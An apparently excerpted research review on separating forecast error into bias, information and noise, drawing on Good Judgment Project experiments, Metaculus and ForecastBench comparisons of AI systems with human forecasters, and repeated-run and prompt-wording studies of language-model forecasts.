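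The project randomly assigned some volunteers to a tutorial on probability and others to no training. The tutorial advised them to look for reference classes (sets of similar past cases), to average estimates from different sources, and to watch for overconfidence, confirmation bias and neglect of base rates. The project also randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of 10 to 15, whose members debated the questions but submitted their own forecasts. At the end of each year, it named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters" and invited them to work together the next year. Because this group was selected for accuracy rather than at random, its results combine the effect of working in an elite team with the effect of its members' talent.

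Satopää and colleagues kept only yes-or-no questions open for at most 180 days, which left 87 to 191 questions per comparison. Their main analysis uses the forecast each person had in place 30 days before the question resolved, even if the person had last changed it weeks earlier. The percentages below express the improvement from each component as a share of the first group's Brier score under the fitted model.

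| Comparison | Questions | Actual Brier scores | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained and trained individuals | 191 | 0.21, 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Untrained and trained teams | 87 | 0.18, 0.16 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Untrained individuals and untrained teams | 87 | 0.22, 0.18 | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Trained individuals and trained teams | 191 | 0.19, 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
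| Trained teams and superforecasters | 140 | 0.14, 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |
| Untrained individuals and superforecasters | 140 | 0.19, 0.08 | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

Noise is the largest component in every row, and the probability that it fell was practically 1 in each. The bias results are less certain. The probability that bias fell was 0.99 or more only in the two comparisons of individuals with teams. It was 0.90 for superforecasters against untrained individuals, even though the estimated contribution of bias was 15.0%.

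Untrained individuals did worse than a constant forecast would have. About 19% of the questions ended in a change from the status quo, so forecasting 0.19 every time would have scored about 0.15, while these volunteers scored 0.19 to 0.22. Nobody knew the 19% in advance, but the volunteers did know something about each question, with BIN estimates of their information ranging from 0.21 to 0.34. They lost more accuracy through noise and bias than they gained from this knowledge.

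### Why training against bias reduced noise

In *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023), several members of the project recall that they had expected training to reduce cognitive biases and teams to prevent groupthink. They were surprised that over half of the improvement from all three methods came from reducing noise. This is slightly overstated for trained people who joined teams, where noise reduction accounts for 8.1 of the 17.9 percentage points of improvement, or 45%.

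Part of the explanation is that psychologists define bias more broadly than the BIN model does. They call any predictable flaw in reasoning a bias, including overconfidence, which the model counts as noise. Someone who reacts too strongly to the details of each case will be too high on some questions and too low on others, and only the average of those errors is bias in the BIN sense. Both groups overestimated change by about the same amount, with an estimated bias of +0.46 for untrained individuals and +0.45 for trained ones, but noise was lower in the trained group, at 0.70 compared with 0.91.

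Satopää and colleagues suggest that correcting bias takes more work than reducing noise. To correct bias, a forecaster has to choose a reference class and collect the cases, for subjects as different as African dictatorships and Japanese share prices. Avoiding extreme answers takes much less effort and reduces noise immediately. Training may also have taught people to use numbers more consistently. Two people who both think an event "very likely" might write 0.9 and 0.95, which are odds of 9 to 1 and 19 to 1, even though they agree about the event. Satopää and colleagues proposed these explanations after seeing the results, and they warn that the explanations may reflect hindsight, since the project's earlier publications hardly mentioned noise.

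*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014), the original report of the experiments, found that training improved both calibration and resolution. This is consistent with training reducing noise, because noise worsens both terms of Murphy's split, as it did in the coin game.

Teams reduced bias. The project had warned them about groupthink and told them to take opposing arguments seriously, and members could share news that others had missed. They could also see each other's forecasts, so a confident and badly wrong answer hurt a member's reputation in the group. Satopää and colleagues think this made people more careful and their forecasts less erratic. People were randomly assigned to teams, but team behaviour was not randomised, so it is harder to tell which part of teamwork mattered. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams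 Tick* analysed the teams' conversations and found that the more cooperative teams, and those that reasoned explicitly about probabilities, were more accurate.

### How the contributions change with time

Satopää and colleagues repeated the analysis for each of the last 60 days before resolution. Each better-performing group's advantage shrank as that date approached. When trained people joined teams, noise accounted for almost half of the improvement throughout. Of the rest, bias mattered more at 60 days and information more in the final weeks. This makes sense because two months ahead there is often little specific news, and the main risk is misjudging how often such events happen. Later there is more news, and teams were better at using it. The improvement from training within teams showed no such shift towards information.

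Superforecasters followed a similar pattern until about ten days before resolution, when they became more biased than ordinary trained teams. By then, their average forecast had dropped below the base rate. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the superforecasters were trying to win. For example, a forecaster who believes an event has a 5% chance might report 0.5%. This improves the score by about 0.0025 if the event doesn't happen and worsens it by almost 0.09 if it does. The exaggeration worsens the score by 0.002 per question on average, but it improves the score 19 times out of 20, which helps someone who cares only about finishing first.

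There is little direct evidence for this. Of the events to which superforecasters gave an average probability below 0.05 five days before resolution, 1% happened, compared with none for trained teams. A rate of 1% is compatible with good calibration at such low probabilities. If the suspicion is right, it is also a problem for the BIN model, which assumes that forecasters don't know about their own bias, because these forecasters would have biased their forecasts knowingly.

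### Averages, markets and Bayesian aggregators

In their follow-up study, Satopää and colleagues treated each method of combining forecasts as a forecaster and compared it with a typical individual from the same tournaments. For untrained individuals 30 days before resolution, a simple average reduced noise, which improved the Brier score by 0.07. It also increased bias and lost information, which together worsened the score by 0.02, leaving a net improvement of 0.05.

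The extra bias arises because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. A person whose evidence supports 0.03 can err upwards by a lot but downwards by very little, so random errors pull the average towards 0.5. Averaging on the probit scale avoids most of this bias. For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.98, the ordinary average is 0.74 and the probit average is about 0.85. In the tournament data, the probit average left bias and information roughly unchanged and improved forecasts only by reducing noise. Larger crowds helped only slightly.

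Averaging can lose information because it treats all disagreement as noise. If three people out of ten have read a decisive report, the other seven forecasts dilute what those three know. Satopää's regularised Bayesian aggregator is designed to estimate how much of the disagreement comes from noise and how much from different knowledge. In large crowds, it usually moves the combined forecast further from 0.5. It improved bias, noise and information, and about half of the gain came from reducing noise. The next largest part came from bias at long horizons and from information at short ones.

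Prediction markets also improved all three components. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of 0.6. Anyone who knows something the price doesn't reflect can profit by trading on it. The markets gave the largest overall improvement of any method that needed no record of past performance, and they improved bias and information more than the Bayesian aggregator did. But only the second year's data were suitable for this comparison, so the estimates fluctuate from day to day.

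The best method depended on how much information the forecasters shared. In crowds made up almost entirely of members of one team, the Bayesian aggregator did worse than the probit average, because it is designed to use differences in knowledge and there were few. For superforecasters, no method was significantly better than averaging, and Satopää and colleagues infer that the superforecasters' remaining disagreements were mostly noise. Mellers and colleagues describe the same pattern for extremising, or pushing a combined forecast away from 0.5, say from 0.7 to 0.9. Extremising helped most with large crowds of independent forecasters and not at all with teams of superforecasters.

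Methods fitted to past outcomes can also fit noise instead of information. A simple recalibration of the probit average performed about as well as more elaborate combinations. At long horizons, however, it sometimes added noise, especially for untrained teams, where the data were scarcest.

### A test with prisoner's dilemma bots

In a tournament, nobody knows the forecasters' true bias, information or noise, so the estimates can't be compared with the true values. Satopää and colleagues therefore ran a pilot in which they controlled all three. They programmed bots to play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player always does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Some bots were more competitive and others more cooperative. People watched several rounds and then forecast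 how the bots would play.

A control group saw relatively few rounds, with little distortion. The other groups each saw one change:

- More information: about twice as many rounds.
- More noise: the same number of rounds as the control group, but with three moves altered at random, either from defection to cooperation or the other way round.
- More bias: the same number of rounds, with some cooperative moves shown as defections and never the reverse.

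The BIN estimates reflected the manipulations. This is better evidence than simulated forecasts provide, because the judgments came from real people, who did not have to follow the model's equations. But the experimenters distorted only the evidence people saw. The pilot therefore does not test whether the model can be used to identify people who read undistorted evidence and habitually exaggerate or hedge, which are the cases where its equations give misleading results.

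### What else could look like noise

Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that the BIN model's noise term could absorb systematic effects that the model leaves out. If the model also fits a trained group better than an untrained one, training will appear to reduce noise when it has only made people's forecasts easier to model.

They reply that noise fell under several different treatments, and that the model recovered the right answers from simulations and from the bots. They also found that versions of the model without a noise or a bias parameter fitted held-out tournament data less well. But all six comparisons use the same tournament and the same assumptions, so an effect missing from the model could distort all of them in the same way.

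One such effect is lasting differences between people, because opposite biases within a group count as noise in the model. Discussion or a shared tutorial could bring volunteers who overestimate change closer to those who underestimate it. The group's measured noise would then fall, even though the change was in individual biases.

A calculation that appears in neither paper suggests that the model also overstates the Brier scores of both untrained individuals and superforecasters by about 0.05. With the published estimates, the model's formula gives expected scores of about 0.24 and 0.13, but the two groups actually scored 0.19 and 0.08. The model does get the difference between the groups right, at 0.11. The cause of the overstatement may be forecasts of exactly 0, which Satopää and colleagues changed to 0.0001. These are so extreme on the probit scale that a bell curve wide enough to cover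 them may also imply more high forecasts than people made. The estimate that removing all noise would eliminate about half of the error is therefore best taken as a rough guide, because it refers to a score that is too high.

*Reduce Noise, Not Cognitive Biases*, an article in the online publication Commoncog, objected that the three components come from an assumed model, which nobody had tried on new tournament data. The article still put the chance that the result was right at 0.75. Later work has applied the BIN model to language models, but this does not count as a replication of the finding about people.

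### A dispute over timing and choice of questions

A more damaging criticism is that volunteers in the experiments chose which questions to answer and when. In *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, Hauenstein and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the first two years with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates ability from people's answers. When they controlled for such factors, the effects of teams and training on ability largely disappeared, shrank or reversed. Strategic habits also helped distinguish superforecasters from other forecasters.

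In *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, Mellers replied that choosing questions and timing well are skills an accurate forecaster needs. She proposed a joint experiment with her critics in which all participants would answer the same questions in the same period.

The BIN study avoids some of this problem by comparing both groups' forecasts on the same list of questions, 30 days before resolution. But not everyone answered every question on the list, and a standing forecast could be a day old or a month old. Some of the benefit credited to teams may therefore come from members reminding each other to update. Such reminders are useful to anyone who wants good forecasts from volunteers, but a benefit from them is little evidence that discussion improved the volunteers' judgment.

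### What carries over to language models

This dispute matters less for language models, because a researcher can make every model answer every question on the same date. The results on averaging also carry over, since they rest largely on arithmetic. Averaging improves on the individuals' mean score by exactly the variance of their forecasts. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026), which studies language-model agents that hold different evidence, relies on this identity, as does Hägele and colleagues' split of repeated forecasts. The identity makes no distinction between kinds of disagreement, so it cannot show whether a better method could have extracted more information. The tournament evidence suggests that the first step in finding out is to check whether the agents have read the same things.

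For a language model, the counterpart of probability training is advice in the prompt. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested prompts that cast the model as a superforecaster, including one with ten rules drawn from research on the best human forecasters, and another prompt that told it to fall back on the base rate. General advice of this kind may do little to reduce bias, since human volunteers who were taught about base rates still overestimated change. Giving a model the relevant base rate is therefore a more promising remedy than telling it that base rates matter.

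The benefits of teamwork in human tournaments apply only partly to language models. Agents can exchange evidence and criticise each other's reasoning, but a rollout has no clear equivalent of the fear of losing face that may have steadied human team members. It also has no clear equivalent of the encouragement that kept volunteers reading the news for months, but a developer can set the number of searches directly.

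Selecting the best performers improves accuracy only if differences in skill persist. They persisted among the volunteers, and they probably persist between different models. Rollouts of one model with the same prompt differ only by chance, so selecting the ones that did best last year would not make future forecasts more accurate.

The dominance of noise is also a finding about these volunteers and does not apply to all forecasting. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* applied the BIN model to a language model trained with different rewards. The version trained on the Brier score improved most through better information and little through reduced noise, and two other versions became noisier.

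## What resolved AI forecasts show

Most evidence about AI forecasters is observational. Organisers put questions to many systems, wait for them to resolve and compare the scores. The scores show how accurate the systems are, but working out whether the remaining error comes from bias, noise or missing information takes further analysis.

### Where AI forecasters stand

In Metaculus's seasonal tournaments, AI systems (bots) answer some of the same questions as ten professional forecasters (Pros). Metaculus combines each team's forecasts and calculates a head-to-head score. On yes-or-no questions, the score is 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to what happened. A negative score means the Pros did better. Wilson gives the bot team's average for six seasons.

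| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The Pros' lead was statistically significant in three of the first four seasons but not in the last two. Individual Pros are still slightly ahead. In summer 2026 they took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. Only the best bots are close to the Pros, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

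Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, on 20 August. AI systems finished first and second in September, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck has a large effect on who wins.

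The other main comparison is ForecastBench, which takes half its questions from data series such as economic statistics and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute described several systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. According to Dominus (2026) in *The Copier Line*, the best system on 11 August, from Cassi AI, scored 76.6 on the market questions, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters. On this index, always answering 0.5 scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100.

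The two scores come from different questions. The superforecasters last took part in July 2024, and 57 of their market questions have resolved, while the AI systems answered later questions. ForecastBench adjusts for this by subtracting the market price's Brier score on each question. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity, partly because the human forecasts are two years old. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but the Forecasting Research Institute also lists the age of the human forecasts as a caveat and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

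ForecastBench also gives forecasters a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market price on the due date, and none did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. Missing information may explain part of this gap, since the due-date price reflects ten more days of news. Across 3,175 questions, the due-date price had a Brier score of 0.0767, better than the older price's 0.0843.

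Missing information does not explain all of the error, however. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 68.1 when the prompt included the older price, but they would have scored about 70.9 by submitting that price unchanged. Their changes to the price made their forecasts worse overall. The cause could be bias, noise or hedging, and the total score is not enough to tell which.

### Three ways to lose the same points

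Very different faults can produce almost the same head-to-head score. Metaculus uses the first case below to illustrate the size of the gap in late 2024, and the other two are additional calculations.

| Fault | True probabilities and Pro's forecasts | Bot's forecasts | Bot's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Always 0.5 | 0.3 or 0.7 at random | −8.7 |
| Bias | Always 0.5 | Always 0.7 | −8.7 |
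| Missing information | 0.3 for half the events, 0.7 for the rest | Always 0.5 | −8.2 |

Averaging many runs would fix the first bot, subtracting 0.2 would fix the second, and only better research would fix the third. The improvement from −20.03 to −1.25 between mid-2025 and spring 2026 could have come from any of these changes or a mixture of them.

Metaculus broke down the spring 2026 score by question type but not by type of error. On yes-or-no questions, the bots' score rose from −14.8 in the second quarter of 2025 to −2.5. On numeric questions, it rose from −23.2 to +3.5, although each season had only 21 of these. The bots therefore caught up on more than one type of question, but the scores don't show whether they had more information or used it more consistently.

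Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's benchmark can separate reliability from resolution, but the agent results they published in April 2026 are simulated, so those results illustrate the method and are not evidence about real systems.

### What the Pros did better in 2024

Metaculus separated calibration from discrimination for the last quarter of 2024. The best bot, pgodzinai, was so far ahead of the others that it alone made up the bot team. To check calibration, Metaculus sorted each side's forecasts into five equal groups, and both sides looked well calibrated.

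The Pros and the bot pgodzinai differed in discrimination, which is how well forecasts separate questions that resolve Yes from those that resolve No. The Pros' average forecast was 44 percentage points higher on questions that resolved Yes than on those that resolved No, compared with 26 points for pgodzinai. The Pros also used more extreme probabilities. Their lowest fifth of forecasts averaged 2% and their highest fifth 87%, compared with 7% and 76% for the bot.

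The size of this effect can be estimated from the Brier score of a perfectly calibrated forecaster, which equals *ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*)(1 − *d*), where *ȳ* is the base rate and *d* is the average forecast on questions that resolved Yes minus the average on questions that resolved No. About a third of the questions resolved Yes, so the formula gives roughly 0.12 for the Pros and 0.16 for pgodzinai.

With about 20 questions in each group, an event frequency near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so this analysis could miss a fairly large miscalibration. It also cannot show whether better discrimination comes from more information or from less noise.

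### The lean towards Yes

Bias is easier to isolate because it is the average of forecast minus outcome. Spiro found averages of +0.118 for GPT-4o, +0.071 for Claude Sonnet and +0.140 for Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 Metaculus questions.

These older models saw only a question and its background text. They could not search and had to answer from memory with a single number and no explanation, so the results may not apply to a current system that searches and reasons before answering.

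Luck in the outcomes shifts all three averages equally. If unusually few events in the sample happened, every model would appear to lean further towards Yes. Luck doesn't affect the differences between models, because the outcomes cancel when one average is subtracted from another. Gemini's forecasts were on average 0.069 higher than Claude's on the same questions.

Some questions had resolved as early as 2019, so the models might have learned the answers in training. Spiro flagged 27.1% of the questions as probably leaked because all three models gave the actual outcome a probability above 0.95. As Spiro argues, leaked questions should make the measured lean smaller, because the models' errors on them are close to zero.

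The filter is less suitable for measuring accuracy. It removes confident answers only if they were right, so it removes easy questions along with leaked ones and keeps the confident mistakes. The Metaculus community's Brier score worsened from 0.084 to 0.100 when Spiro removed the flagged questions, which suggests these questions were also easier for people.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

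Spiro concludes from the 0.77 correlation between the models' errors that they act as "a single oracle with noise". But the errors are measured against the same outcomes, which inflates the correlation, and Spiro does not correct for this. Removing the flagged questions left the correlation at 0.78 and does not remove the inflation.

The inflation occurs even when forecasters know entirely different things. Suppose one player in the two-toss game sees only the first toss and another sees only the second. Each forecasts 0.5 after seeing heads and 0 after seeing tails, the best possible forecast given what they know. When both tosses land heads, both errors are −0.5. In every other case, at least one of the errors is zero. Over many games, the two players' errors have a correlation of 0.5.

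The correlation can be even higher on real questions. For two calibrated forecasters whose forecasts vary equally, it is

(*V* − 2*v* + *c*)/(*V* − *v*)

where *V* is the variance of the outcomes, *v* is the variance of each forecaster's forecasts and *c* is the covariance between the two sets of forecasts. If a third of the questions resolve Yes, *V* is 0.222. The variance of GPT-4o's errors was about 0.169, which would make *v* about 0.053 for a calibrated forecaster. With no information in common, *c* is zero and the correlation is 0.69. GPT-4o was not calibrated, so this is only a rough guide, but most of the reported 0.77 could arise without any shared mistakes.

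The 0.77 correlation also leaves out the models' shared lean towards Yes, because calculating it subtracts each model's average error. The evidence that the models have similar biases is that all three average errors are positive.

Spiro compares the 0.77 correlation with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research reported for people. It would be fairer to calculate the human correlation from the same yes-or-no questions. To measure shared mistakes directly, researchers have to remove the effect of the outcomes, for example by correlating the models' forecasts separately for questions that resolved Yes and questions that resolved No. But models that know the same facts will still agree, which is not an error.

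Under the BIN model, if the covariance between two language models' interpretations exceeds the information held by the less informed one, at least the excess must be shared noise. This inference relies on the BIN model's assumptions and has the same difficulty with hedging. The cleanest solution is to use events with known probabilities, so that the researcher can subtract the true probability, rather than the outcome, from each forecast.

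The same problem affects a result about where the biases come from. Spiro averaged the errors within each of five subjects and found that the models' pattern closely matched that of human forecasters before ChatGPT (a correlation of 0.87). On technology questions, for example, the models' average error was +0.249 and the humans' was +0.250. Spiro infers that the models inherited human biases from their training text.

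But there were only 16 technology questions from that period, and both averages depend on how many of those events happened. If several likely events didn't happen, just by chance, people and models would both appear biased. After ChatGPT's launch, the correlation fell to −0.28. Spiro gives one model figure per subject, apparently covering both periods, and about three quarters of the questions are from the earlier one. The model figures therefore share more outcomes with the earlier human figures than with the later ones, which could explain part of the drop even if people's forecasting didn't change.

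### Hedging, overconfidence or a lean

Other evidence seems to point in different directions. Metaculus found the bot team underconfident in the third quarter of 2024, and Alur and colleagues added a correction to their system because its forecasts were too close to 0.5. A later Metaculus synthesis, *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), reports that recalibration improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions from the first half of 2025, so their probabilities still had a systematic error.

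Many bot makers worry more about overconfidence. In the autumn 2025 tournament, 38% of winners set limits on how high or low a forecast could go, and among winners this correlated with better scores (0.48), according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. One reason for such limits is that bots sometimes mistake an open question for one that has already resolved and answer with near certainty. Another bot maker, whom Metaculus surveyed in mid-2025, had a bot that leaned strongly towards Yes. He stopped submitting forecasts above 0.5, but this did not help, because other bots answered those questions correctly.

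These reports can be consistent, because a bot can be too cautious on most questions and far too confident on a few where it has misread a date or a unit. Recalibration can help correct the excess caution, and limits on extreme probabilities can help with the overconfidence.

Some of the apparent lean towards Yes may also come from hedging towards 0.5, because base rates in these tournaments are low. In the second quarter of 2025, 80% of the yes-or-no questions resolved No, so a forecaster who always answered 0.5 would have had an average error of +0.30. With a base rate of one third, the same forecaster's average error would be +0.17, which is more than any of Spiro's models showed.

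Forecasts near 0.5 are more informative. A forecaster who only hedges pulls high and low forecasts towards the middle but leaves 0.5 where it is, so about half of the events given 0.5 should happen. When Spiro's models gave forecasts of about 0.5, the events typically happened less than half the time. Spiro calls this overconfidence, but in this report's terms it is bias. The models may have given 0.5 in place of "don't know" on questions where the base rate would have been a better forecast.

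The lean may depend on the whole system as much as on the model. The bot pgodzinai made its forecasts with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are close to two of the models Spiro tested. Its average forecast was 50% on questions that resolved Yes and about 24% on those that resolved No. Twice as many questions resolved No as Yes, so its overall average was about 33%, almost exactly the share that resolved Yes. Unlike the models in Spiro's test, pgodzinai was given news, averaged several runs, and had instructions saying that 35% of Metaculus questions resolve Yes and that it had been overconfident in the past. The questions also differed, so the comparison cannot show which difference removed the lean.

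Metaculus similarly asks its own bots for the outcome if nothing changes and tells them that good forecasters give the status quo extra weight. Spiro's prompt contained no such advice. Two researchers could therefore measure different biases in the same model because one of them had written a prompt to correct for bias.

The subject of the questions is a less convincing explanation. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) asked four models, without search, 25 questions in each of six subjects. The models were right on 84% to 88% of questions about geopolitics but only 40% to 56% about finance. This gap may reflect differences in the questions more than in the models' knowledge. Three of the four models scored exactly 84% on geopolitics, and a program that always answered No would get the same score if 21 of the 25 events did not happen. In finance, whether the S&P 500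 will be above 6,050 on a certain day can be close to a coin toss, so even the best possible forecaster would often get such questions wrong.

Karkar and Chopra's calibration figures are harder to use. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly, yet its Brier score on them was 0.40. If a model answers Yes only when it gives Yes a probability of at least 0.5, the squared error is at most 0.25 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the score should be no higher than 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34. The likely cause is that the prompt asked for an answer and a confidence, while the scoring formula needs the probability of Yes. A model that answers No with a confidence of 0.85 is giving Yes a probability of 0.15, but the formula would use 0.85. This may have made GPT-4.1 look far more overconfident than it was.

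Question wording may also matter, but tournaments rarely test it. In 2024 Metaculus split some multiple-choice questions into yes-or-no questions, one for each option. Exactly one option could happen, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%, but bots' totals often exceeded 150%. Even before the outcomes were known, this showed that the bots overestimated Yes on average, but it didn't show why. With five equally likely options, a bot's total reaches 150% if it hedges by raising each forecast from 20% to 30%, or if it adds 10 percentage points to every forecast, whatever the question.

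### What tournaments leave uncontrolled

The seasonal scores also come from different kinds of questions. In 2024 all the questions were yes-or-no, and those Metaculus gave the Pros were somewhat harder and more uncertain than those it gave only to the bots. In early 2025 it added numeric and multiple-choice questions, and staff chose the Pros' questions by hand to cover varied subjects (Wilson and Bash, 2025, *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results*). The next season, Metaculus mostly sampled the Pros' questions at random. These differences may explain some of the change in the bots' scores.

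The competitors changed too. Most entrants could update their bots during a season, and the Pros had gained experience as a team and access to better AI tools. Metaculus's own GPT-4o bot, which stayed nearly the same, fell from 4th of 55 in its first season to 82nd of 96 in its fourth. This suggests the other bots improved, but it doesn't show whether they had more information or less noise.

The two teams also had different information. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus gave bots two hours to answer each question and the Pros two days, and the Pros could read each other's forecasts and comments. A gap between the teams therefore reflects differences in time, research and discussion as well as judgment.

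In late 2024, the bot pgodzinai and the Pros forecast whether Nvidia would be the world's most valuable company at the end of the year. The bot gave a 3% chance because it lacked Nvidia's current market value and used $1.2 trillion instead. The Pros knew that the value was $3.6 trillion and gave 72%. Nvidia did not finish first, so the bot scored better.

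## Asking the same question repeatedly and in different words

Asking a forecaster the same question repeatedly shows whether its errors are erratic or consistent, which a tournament score does not show. Unlike a person, a language model can answer each time without remembering its earlier answers, so a researcher can ask it the same question hundreds of times.

The researcher first collects many rollouts with the same model, prompt and forecast date. The researcher then rewords the question without changing its meaning, and finally asks logically related questions, such as whether the event will fail to happen. The researcher can do all of this without knowing any outcomes, but needs outcomes to tell which forecasts were right.

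### Runs, wordings and models

Suppose a model forecasts 0.60, 0.62 and 0.64 when asked a question three times, and 0.70, 0.72 and 0.74 when the researcher rewords it. A second model forecasts about 0.40 with either wording. Repeated runs differ by a few percentage points, the average forecasts for the two wordings differ by ten, and the two models differ by more than twenty. Someone who only repeated the first model's first prompt would see a spread of four points and might conclude that the forecast was reliable.

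Repeated runs of one model with one prompt show only the variation between runs. If every run does its own searches, some of that variation comes from different evidence. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, instead did the research once per question and put the results into a fixed prompt, so their runs differed only in how a model judged the same material.

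A model's answers still vary somewhat at a temperature of zero, the setting at which it always picks the most likely next word. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), repeated runs at this setting differed in whether the answer was correct about 0.2% to 4.9% of the time.

### What averaging removes

Write the forecast from run *i* as *q* + *c* + *e*ᵢ. Here *q* is the event's true probability, *c* is the error that all runs share, and *e*ᵢ is the error peculiar to that run. The run errors average zero, have variance τ² and are independent of each other. Adding up *n* of them gives a variance of *n*τ², and dividing the sum by *n* divides the variance by *n*², which leaves τ²/*n*. The expected Brier score of the average is then

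*q*(1 − *q*) + *c*² + τ²/*n*

If an event has a probability of 0.7, and forecasts of it have a shared error of +0.1 and run errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, a single forecast has an expected score of 0.21 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.230. Averaging five runs lowers this to 0.222, which is most of the possible improvement. Averaging ten lowers it to 0.221, and no number of runs lowers it below 0.220.

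The shared error *c* may come from a bias that also affects other questions, an article that every run misreads, or a fact that every run lacks. We cannot determine which of these caused the error by repeating the question.

### How far forecasts move between runs

In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), several models each forecast six times whether each of 150 phase 3 cancer trials would be completed. For every model, the median standard deviation between runs was about 2 percentage points. The average forecasts ranged from 65.8% for Claude to 71.4% for GPT-5.5, but 75.4% of the trials were completed, so the averages were 4 to 10 points too low.

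Claude's average error adds about 0.096² = 0.009 to its Brier score, while a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.02 adds only 0.0004, so averaging more runs would hardly have improved the score. The average error could partly be due to hedging, since most of the trials were completed.

The median also obscures how unstable some of DeepSeek's forecasts were. They never changed for 43% of the trials, but for about a fifth they jumped between 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0 in half the runs and 1 in the other half have a variance of 0.25, over 600 times the typical figure. DeepSeek scored 0.223, worse than the 0.193 from always forecasting the base rate. Recalibration improved its score to 0.148.

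*CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) obtained three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses and found that about 96% of the variance in forecasts was between responses rather than between repeated calls. However, a model that repeated its mistakes would also give consistent forecasts.

### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

*The Hot Mess of AI* also examined what makes a model's errors vary, using multiple-choice questions, software repairs and questionnaires about AI safety rather than forecasts. Across these tasks, Hägele and colleagues found that variance made up a larger share of the models' error when the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

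Harder questions tend to produce longer reasoning, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the samples for each science question, and the attempts at each repair, at the median length. Variance still made up a larger share of the error in the longer half, although accuracy was similar. A larger reasoning budget, by contrast, improved performance and slightly reduced variance's share for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Perhaps unusually long runs have often gone wrong, whereas a larger budget gives a model room to correct itself.

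Larger models were not reliably more consistent. In the Qwen3 family, they made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones the share of error due to variance stayed level or rose, though the results were quite scattered.

The study also tested averaging directly, using 320 answers per science question from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The variance fell in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of answers averaged, and the bias did not change, as expected from the algebra. But each multiple-choice sample had different worked examples in its prompt, so the measured variance combines the effects of rerunning the model and changing the prompt. It is not yet known whether longer reasoning makes probability forecasts noisier. A forecaster who reasons for longer may also search more, which could add information along with the noise.

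### Changing the prompt

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* compared rewording with resampling by giving four models factual and mathematical questions in seven equivalent wordings and sampling five answers to each wording. Five attempts spread over five wordings were 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points more likely to include at least one correct answer than five attempts at one wording, and 0.5 to 11.3 points less likely to be all correct. Resampling a single wording therefore missed some of the instability in the models' answers.

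The largest experiment on forecasts changed the instructions around the question. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* compared 37 prompts with a bare request for a probability, using four models from 2024 and 100 questions that resolved that December. The table shows the five prompts whose effect was statistically significant in the simpler of two analyses.

| Prompt | Mean forecast | Standard deviation | Change in Brier score |
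|---|---|---|---|
| Bare request | 0.453 | 0.185 | |
| Asks how many of 100 similar cases would end in Yes | 0.427 | 0.202 | −0.019 |
| Asks for the base rate first | 0.428 | 0.207 | −0.016 |
| "Step-Back" | 0.455 | 0.200 | −0.015 |
| "Bayesian Reasoning" | 0.476 | 0.250 | +0.025 |
| "Propose-Evaluate-Select" | 0.470 | 0.224 | +0.028 |

The simpler analysis treated each forecast as independent evidence, although all four models answered the same 100 questions. The main analysis accounted for this overlap and confirmed only the two harmful effects. Warnings against overconfidence, offers of a tip and appeals to high stakes made no significant difference in either analysis.

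The paper does not divide these changes into components, but Yates's split allows a rough estimate of them. In this split, variance adds to the error and covariance with the outcomes reduces it. The share of questions that resolved Yes is unknown, so the following calculation assumes that it was between 20% and 50%.

With the Bayesian prompt, the variance of the forecasts rose by 0.028, while their covariance with the outcomes rose by only 0.001 to 0.008. Most of the added variation was therefore noise, in the broad sense that includes exaggeration. The prompt that told models to propose, evaluate and select did even worse, producing forecasts that varied more than those from the bare request but followed the outcomes less closely.

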